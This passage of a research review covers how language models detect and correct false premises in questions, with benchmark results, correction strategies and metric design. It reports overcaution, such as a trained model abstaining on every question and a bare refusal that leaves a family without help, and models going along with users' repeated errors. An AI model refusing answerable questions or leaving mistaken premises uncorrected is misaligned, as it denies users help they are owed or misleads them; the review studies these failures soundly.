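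After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost stopped abstaining. The reward may explain this, because a correct "No Answer" earned 1 while a perfect answer to an answerable question earned 2. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so a model that couldn't identify them would usually earn more by answering. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on everything.

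These results are less encouraging than those of Shi and colleagues, who tested their models on unanswerable factual questions but not on answerable ones. Zhou and colleagues tested both and concluded that abstention is hard to transfer to other domains.

### Transfer of internal signals

Signals inside a model also transfer only in part. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* identified a direction in the hidden states that separates sound prompts about maths and code from impossible ones, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Its AUROC on these prompts averaged 0.94 across 11 models. On FalseQA, without further training, directions of this kind scored from 0.59, only a little better than guessing, to 0.90, high enough for a useful detector. The paper used FalseQA only to test detection, so it doesn't show that steering along this direction would make a model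 correct false premises. Wagner's probes, which moved from SelfAware to CREPE, scored between 0.59 and 0.90.

A small change in wording can be enough to weaken a method, even when the subject and the false fact stay the same. In an experiment with Llama-2 13B, Yuan and colleagues found the attention heads to suppress using one wording of a question about a film with a false release date. They then tested the same heads on four wordings:

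| Wording | Accuracy with heads found on the first wording | Accuracy in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the film X released in [false year]? | 82% | 82% |
| What was the film X, released in [false year], about? | 85% | 81% |
| What was the [false year] film X about? | 20% | 50% |
| Who are the main characters in the [false year] film X? | 13% | 24% |

The heads worked well when the year followed the film's title, as it did in the wording used to find them, but much less well when the year came first. The second and third questions ask for the same thing, so the difference must come from the phrasing.

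### Which kinds of false premise are hardest

A model may also handle some kinds of error better than others. The annotators of FalseQA sorted most of their questions into eight kinds:

| Kind of error | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 23.2% | How long has the Sun been transparent? |
| Action | 19.7% | How far can a fish walk on the street? |
| Scope | 19.6% | Which villain fought Harry Potter in *A Song of Ice and Fire*? |
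| Entity | 11.3% | What's the most common colour of human wings? |
| Event | 8.3% | When did Zuckerberg start Google? |
| Logic | 6.7% | How do you sit down while walking? |
| Causality | 5.6% | Why does drinking more water make you thirstier? |
| Index | 4.6% | What is the 50th largest province in China? |

Hu and colleagues found that trained models were generally least accurate on index errors, while logic and causality errors were easy, though the pattern varied between models. Questions that offered a choice of answers were also hard, and plain factual questions were easy.

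One likely explanation is that the questions require different amounts of knowledge. A model can tell from the meanings of the words that sitting down while walking is a contradiction. To reject the question about the 50th largest province, it has to know roughly how many provinces China has. The wording also provides few clues, since a question about "the 5th largest province" would be sound. If this explanation is right, a habit of checking should transfer best to premises that contradict themselves and worst to those that depend on an exact number or date.

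Little evidence supports this explanation. If the test questions had the same mix as the full set, only about 32 of the 687 false-premise questions had index errors. The models had also trained on all eight kinds, so the results show which kinds are hard to learn but not whether training on some kinds helps with others. Researchers could test that by leaving one kind out of the training data and using it only in the test.

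### Objects that aren't in the picture

A model can check a premise about an image by looking for the object, without having to remember the relevant fact. *See, Say, and Segment* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2023) studied models that mark the part of an image a user describes. An existing model, LISA, always marked something, even when the object wasn't there. LISA was based on LLaVA, a general model that could often detect when an object was missing. Training it to mark objects had apparently erased that ability, which shows that a model can lose the ability to check premises when it learns a new task.

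Wu and colleagues trained a new model, SESAME, to say when an object is absent and suggest what the user probably meant. They made their training data in three steps:

1. Take a correct description, such as "a cat on the chair".
2. Have GPT-3.5 change one object, attribute or relation, for example to produce "a dog on the chair".
3. Pair the false description with the original, which serves as the correction.

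The training data contained nine true descriptions for every false one, plus ordinary questions about images to preserve the model's other skills. It also included descriptions of random absent objects, which the model should reject without suggesting an alternative. Without these examples, the model might learn to guess at corrections, such as changing "left" to "right", instead of examining the image.

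In one test, SESAME rejected 67.9% of the false descriptions and 3.4% of the true ones. If 13% of descriptions were false, about 75% of its rejections would be correct, a much higher share than most text-based methods achieve. The large proportion of true descriptions in its training data may have helped.

SESAME's suggestions scored up to 0.67 on a measure of how closely they matched a correct description. Wu and colleagues describe this as feedback "judged helpful up to 67% of the time", but an average similarity score doesn't show how many suggestions would have helped a user. GPT-3.5 produced the false descriptions in the training and test data, so these results don't show how SESAME would handle the mistakes people make.

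A person is more likely to mistake a newspaper for a magazine than for a television. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on such look-alikes, using 258 photographs and four questions about each. The examples below describe a photograph that contains a newspaper but no magazine or television.

| Type of question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is a visible object there? | Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
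| Is a look-alike there? | Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Presupposes an ordinary absent object | Is the television to the left or right of the newspaper? | 72.8% |
| Presupposes an absent look-alike | Is the magazine to the left or right of the newspaper? | 43.5% |

Replacing an ordinary absent object with a look-alike lowered accuracy by 29 points, even though the form of the question was the same. As with text, models did much better when asked directly about the object than when the question presupposed it. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, rejected 75% of the presupposed look-alikes, and the smallest Gemma model rejected 2%.

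Reasoning before answering lowered average accuracy on the hardest questions from 61% to 40% across the five models tested with and without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treated weak visual evidence as support for the object named in the question.

Qwen3.5-Plus chose the look-alikes and was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage over models that would have labelled an object differently. The test also has no questions about where the newspaper is, so it doesn't measure how often a model that rejects the magazine would wrongly reject an object that is there.

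None of the ten models had SESAME's training, so these results don't show whether SESAME would work as well with look-alikes. They do suggest that a model that rejects obviously absent objects may handle understandable mistakes less well. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li and colleagues sorted false premises about images into three types and thirteen subtypes. Training on some subtypes and testing on the others would be a natural next step.

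### Three transfers that still need testing

A limited search found no experiment that fine-tuned a model on one set of false-premise questions and tested it on another. Three such tests would be particularly useful.

**From invented questions to natural ones.** Hu and colleagues told their annotators to write obvious false premises, partly because the mistakes people really make are hard for others to spot. A model trained on questions about human wings may therefore be poorly prepared for a forum question with a subtle mistake. False-premise questions can also be made by swapping names in sound questions. *MultiHoax* (2025), a set of false-premise questions that take several steps of reasoning, criticises an earlier set made this way because the wording can be unnatural and some premises may be unverifiable rather than false. A model trained on such questions could learn to recognise awkward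 wording, which would help little with questions from real users.

**From common knowledge to specialist knowledge.** A habit of challenging premises without the knowledge to check them would do the most harm in specialist fields. The cancer-drug test comes closest to measuring this kind of transfer, but it relied on drug names that models could already match. Chen and colleagues chose their 50 training drugs from five groups, ranging from names that are very common in online text to much rarer ones. Researchers could use similar groups to test whether a trained model gives correct reasons less often, and refuses needlessly more often, as names become rarer.

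**From one language to another.** Zhou and colleagues worked only in English and suggest testing other languages. A model trained to correct false premises in English might still try to correct them in Swahili but have more trouble recalling the relevant facts. Researchers could translate FalseQA's question pairs and also ask about each premise directly in both languages. If the model answered the direct questions correctly in Swahili but still accepted the false premises, the correction behavior hadn't transferred. If it got the direct questions wrong, more training on corrections probably wouldn't help, but retrieving the missing facts might.

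## Writing corrections that still answer the user's need

A model can notice and correct a false premise without helping the person who held it. Kaplan (1978), in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, argued that a program should correct the assumption behind a loaded question instead of answering literally. Suppose a college offered no chemistry course last spring, and someone asks how many students failed it. "None" is literally true but suggests that the course ran and everyone passed. Yu and colleagues describe Kaplan's alternative as a "corrective indirect response" that denies the presupposition, which here means replying that the college didn't offer the course.

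The denial prevents a misunderstanding but may not give the asker what they wanted. Someone who wants to know how hard the course is could use the figures from the last time it ran.

### Which explanations people preferred

Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of reply to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. Five participants from an internal Google platform saw the replies two at a time and chose the one they preferred, or marked both as good or both as bad. With six pairings per question, this came to 3,000 judgements. One question asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel:

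| Kind of reply | Content |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The question is unanswerable |
| Failed presupposition | The question is unanswerable because the system couldn't verify that anyone sells these squirrels |
| Irrelevant reason | The question is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 cm and can glide |
| Output of a search-based system | The owner of a gnome decided not to sell it on eBay |

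The reply with an irrelevant reason was a control, in case people simply preferred longer replies. Participants preferred the reply that identified the failed presupposition to each of the other three, most clearly to the bare refusal. People apparently want to know what is wrong with their question. But none of the replies was designed to supply the true fact or answer a related question, so the study doesn't show how much more people would value that help. The study also had only five participants, which is a small sample regardless of how many judgements each one made.

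### The parts of a useful correction

A useful correction has up to four parts:

1. Name the false premise.
2. Give the true fact, with a reason if the asker might doubt it.
3. Answer the nearest question the asker may have meant.
4. If several questions are plausible and the model can't answer them all briefly, ask which one the person meant.

A reply that leaves out the first part can be on topic but miss the confusion. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a Reddit user asked how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The user had assumed that both forces act on the same object and so cancel out. GPT-3 wrote several replies about Newton's laws, but none identified this mistake, and one wrongly claimed that the reaction isn't always instantaneous.

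"When did Zuckerberg start Google?" has two likely readings, depending on which name is wrong:

| Reading | What the asker wants | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The asker means Google | The year Google began | "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google, not Zuckerberg. They started it in 1998." |
| The asker means Facebook | The year Facebook began | "Zuckerberg started Facebook, not Google. He launched it in 2004." |
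| Either is possible | One of the two years | "Zuckerberg didn't start Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in 1998, and he launched Facebook in 2004." |

If the conversation has been about Facebook, the second reply is probably best. Without that context, the third adds only a few words, while asking which company the person meant would delay the answer. Asking makes more sense when each answer would take a lot of work. If someone requests a long essay on how Zuckerberg started Google, the model should state who founded each company and ask which one the essay should cover.

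If the false premise is that there is only one answer, Kim and colleagues suggest giving them all.

### When a refusal leaves a patient without help

The person in the Cancer-Myth example, whose mother has advanced lymphoma, believes that nobody will treat it at this stage and asks what to expect. These invented replies all avoid endorsing that belief:

| Kind of reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't answer this because it contains a mistaken assumption." |
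| Correction alone | "It isn't true that doctors won't treat advanced lymphoma." |
| Correction with help | "Doctors can often treat advanced lymphoma, and some types are curable even at this stage. What to expect depends on the type and on your mother's general health. A lymphoma specialist can explain what treatment might achieve and how it would affect her. Palliative care can ease her symptoms during treatment too." |

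The refusal doesn't identify the mistaken assumption, so the family may still believe treatment is impossible. The correction alone removes that belief but gives them no next step. The third reply answers the original question as far as the facts allow and directs the family to someone who can answer the rest. It also avoids promising a cure, which would replace one false belief with another.

### CREPE's writing task

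Yu and colleagues tested whether models could state a question's false presupposition and correct it. Every question in this task had one, so the models didn't have to decide whether to object. In the easier version, they also received the popular Reddit comment that annotators had used to label the question. In the harder version, they received passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

The researchers compared three approaches:

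- **Copying** repeats the question as the presupposition and the whole comment as the correction.
- **Separate models** use one generator for presuppositions and another for corrections.
- **A unified model** learns to write both as corrections. In training, each presupposition follows the phrase "It is not the case that". To get a presupposition from the trained model, the program makes it begin with that phrase and keeps the words that come next.

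The table's automatic score measures how many words a text shares with the human-written reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the human scores, two people rated each output from 0 to 3 on a sample of 200 test questions. Consistency means that the presupposition and the correction concern the same topic and contradict each other.

| Source given | Approach | Presupposition: automatic / human | Correction: automatic / human | Consistency: human |
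|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Copying | 44.7 / – | 27.0 / – | – |
| | Separate | 47.7 / 1.8 | 38.0 / 1.9 | 1.6 |
| | Unified | 49.2 / 2.0 | 31.4 / 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia | Separate | 45.9 / 1.8 | 24.9 / 0.6 | 1.6 |
| | Unified | 46.3 / 1.8 | 28.4 / 0.6 | 2.8 |
| None | Human-written reference | – / 2.8 | – / 2.7 | 2.9 |

The automatic scores are a poor guide to quality. Copying the question as the presupposition scored 44.7, close to the best model's 49.2, because a presupposition usually shares many words with its question. When the models were given Wikipedia passages, the unified model's corrections scored 3.5 points higher than the separate models' on the automatic measure, but people rated them equally. Given the comment instead, the separate models did better on both measures, but by much more in the human ratings.

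The unified model's corrections often began with "It is not the case that", even when the program didn't require the phrase. Denying the presupposition makes the two texts consistent, but the raters also wanted a reason and gave the corrections low scores. More seriously, about half of the "false" presuppositions the models wrote were true, so a system that showed users these outputs would often correct something they had right.

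The generators were small models, and current models write much better. But the results still show why corrections should be scored on their facts and reasons instead of on how many words they share with a reference answer.

### DEDUCE: planning what comes after the correction

DEDUCE, the method of Wang and colleagues that an earlier section covered as fine-tuning, plans each reply before writing it. One test question states that William Lipscomb won the 1976 Nobel Prize in Physics, then asks why he won the 1977 prize in Chemistry. He won only the 1976 prize in Chemistry. Without DEDUCE, the model gave the right reason, his work on chemical compounds called boranes, but left both errors uncorrected. DEDUCE handles the question in three stages:

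1. **Detect.** The model splits the question into claims, judges each one, and looks for claims that contradict each other. It then summarizes the errors in a sentence or two.
2. **Devise.** One prompt drafts a plan for the reply. Another checks the plan for missed errors, needless corrections and steps that won't lead to a right answer. If the two can't agree within a set number of rounds, a third prompt writes the final plan.
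3. **Correct.** The model follows the plan by identifying the errors, giving the true facts with reasons, and answering the question on the corrected basis. Here it explains that Lipscomb won the 1976 prize in Chemistry, not Physics, for his work on boranes.

The researchers made the MisFactQA questions by replacing one item in a verified fact with a wrong one of the same type, then writing the result into a question. Some questions have a single false premise, some contradict themselves, and others combine several errors. Two annotators checked every question and kept only those on which they fully agreed. The final set has 1,140 questions, 600 of them for testing.

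A judge model grades each reply from 1 to 5. A reply that reinforces or ignores the error gets a 1 or 2 and counts as misled. A reply that corrects most of the errors but doesn't adequately answer the question gets a 4, and one that also answers it adequately gets a 5. The correction rate counts 4s and 5s together, so it doesn't show how many of the corrected replies adequately answered the question. The judge separately marks whether the reply is factually accurate. The table shows the MisFactQA results when DEDUCE runs as prompts, without fine-tuning.

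| Model | Method | Misled | Corrected | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 51.5% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| | DEDUCE prompts | 18.2% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.5% | 36.2% | 30.2% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 74.3% | 44.6% |
| | DEDUCE prompts | 10.9% | 79.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 71.9% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
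| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4% | 53.9% | 37.5% |
| | DEDUCE prompts | 20.1% | 64.4% | 57.8% |

In the Llama results, ordinary fine-tuning came within about 5 points of DEDUCE's correction rate, but its accuracy was 25 points lower. At least 30% of its replies counted as corrections even though the judge marked them inaccurate.

Planning seems to account for much of this difference. Without the planning stage, Llama's correction rate fell only from 79.4% to 70.3%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 44.8%. This test covered only one model, so the effect may be smaller on others. A simpler prompt can sometimes do almost as well as DEDUCE. On DeepSeek-V3, DEDUCE raised accuracy on MisFactQA from 69.9% to 84.6%, while a prompt with worked examples reached 83.8%.

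DEDUCE doesn't always address the asker's need. Its planning prompt lets the model stop after the correction if the false premise invalidates the whole question. In one of the prompt's examples, someone asks why looking directly at the sun relaxes the eyes. The sample plan explains only that this doesn't relax them and can burn the retina. The warning is essential, but a person with tired eyes also needs a safe way to rest them, such as a break from the screen.

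### When the user repeats the mistake

A user may keep using a false description after the model has corrected it. *FPCO-Dialog* tests this with 1,080 images and a ten-turn conversation about each. The first three questions describe an object correctly, and the next seven repeat the same error about its identity, an attribute or its location. For example, the user might keep calling a train a bus.

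Two judge models decided whether each reply corrected the error. They also counted replies that clearly used the right description without mentioning the mistake. The table shows the average share of replies they counted as corrections for five of the 20 models.

| Model | First question with the error | Seventh question with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 58.9% |
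| GPT-5.4 | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3% | 8.3% |

For ten of the 20 models, the correction rate had fallen by more than 5 points by the end. Some decline may be reasonable, because a user who has seen one correction may not want another in every reply. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 usually didn't correct the error even the first time, so avoiding repetition can't explain most of their failures to correct it. The models challenged the correct descriptions in the first three questions only about 1% of the time.

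In this test, "cooperation" means answering without correcting the error, and answers aren't graded for quality, so the results don't show whether models stayed helpful. Some replies corrected the error and also answered the question. When a user described an aeroplane's red stripes as blue and asked whether its wings were horizontal, Qwen3.6-Plus corrected the colour and then answered yes. Other replies answered correctly without mentioning the error. In those cases, the model may have missed the error or ignored it as harmless.

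### Placement, length and tone

People usually put a correction early. Yu and colleagues examined 50 popular Reddit comments that corrected a false premise and found a verbal cue, such as "not" or "actually", in 68% of them. About 80% of these cues were in the first sentence, and the explanation followed. This order suits serious errors because someone who reads only the beginning still learns about the mistake.

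A correction can also be short. The comments in CREPE averaged about 93 words, but annotators condensed the corrections in them to about 17. A model could likewise give the correction in one sentence and use the rest of the reply for the explanation and answer. In the lymphoma example, most of the reply should be about what the family can do.

There is less evidence about tone. Some of the popular comments used blunt phrases such as "You are mistaken", but the upvotes came from other readers and don't show how the asker felt. A safe approach is to describe the facts instead of the user. "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google" corrects the mistake as clearly as "You're wrong about Google" and is more informative.

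A minor error needs only a passing correction if fixing it wouldn't change the answer and if believing it would do the user little harm. When someone asks why David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999, the model can reply that he won it in 1998, not 1999, for his role in the Northern Ireland peace process. Without "not 1999", the user might not notice the correction. The reply also meets the requirement in DEDUCE's final planning prompt to deny every false premise directly, without needing a separate paragraph about the date.

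Even people disagree about which errors are worth correcting. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, people had to identify false presuppositions without seeing the popular comment. The researchers attributed about four of the 44 errors to disagreement over whether a false presupposition was important enough to correct. These disagreements often involved presuppositions that were false only because of exceptions. For example, one person asked how insects survive winter when they live for such a short time. A reply can mention in a clause that some insects live longer, then explain how insects survive the cold.

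Such partial errors may be common. About 25% of the questions in CREPE contain false presuppositions, but another study of the same forum found them in only 10%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study not counting presuppositions that commenters had only partly rejected.

### Measuring correction and help together

A score for correction alone can reward a lecture as much as a helpful reply. These invented replies to "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" show why:

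| Reply | Corrects the premise? | Gives the date the asker probably wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Zuckerberg didn't start Google." | Yes | No |
| Three paragraphs about Google's founders and the importance of checking facts, with no dates | Yes | No |
| "2004." | No | Only if they meant Facebook |
| "Zuckerberg didn't start Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it in 1998, and he launched Facebook in 2004." | Yes | Yes |

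A correction score rates the first, second and fourth replies equally. If the judge also favours thorough explanations, the lecture could score highest. Training on that score would not reward a model for including the dates.

A better way to address this problem would be to report the share of replies that accurately correct the premise and also accurately answer the likely question. Separate averages for correction and help wouldn't fully solve it, because a model would score 50% on each if half of its replies only corrected the premise and the other half only answered the question.

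For a judge to grade whether a reply helps the user, the test should list each question's false premise, the true fact, the questions the user may have meant and their answers. A reply would succeed if it corrected the premise and either answered a likely question or, when a direct answer would be impractical, asked which question the user meant. MisFactQA's accuracy measure does some of this, but its reference answers sometimes only correct the premise. For example, one question asks how bowls of onions around the house combat the cold virus. The reference answer explains that no scientific evidence supports this, but it doesn't mention anything that does help with a cold.

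The measure should also account for how serious the error is, so that a brief "not 1999" can earn full marks for correcting a year, but a passing remark that a cancer is treatable can't. It should include questions with true premises and grade those answers for accuracy.

The most direct test would involve people who hold the mistaken belief. Researchers could record what each person wanted to find out, show them a reply, and then check whether they had learned the true fact and got the information they came for. For the Google question, researchers would then ask each person who founded the company and whether the reply gave the date they wanted.
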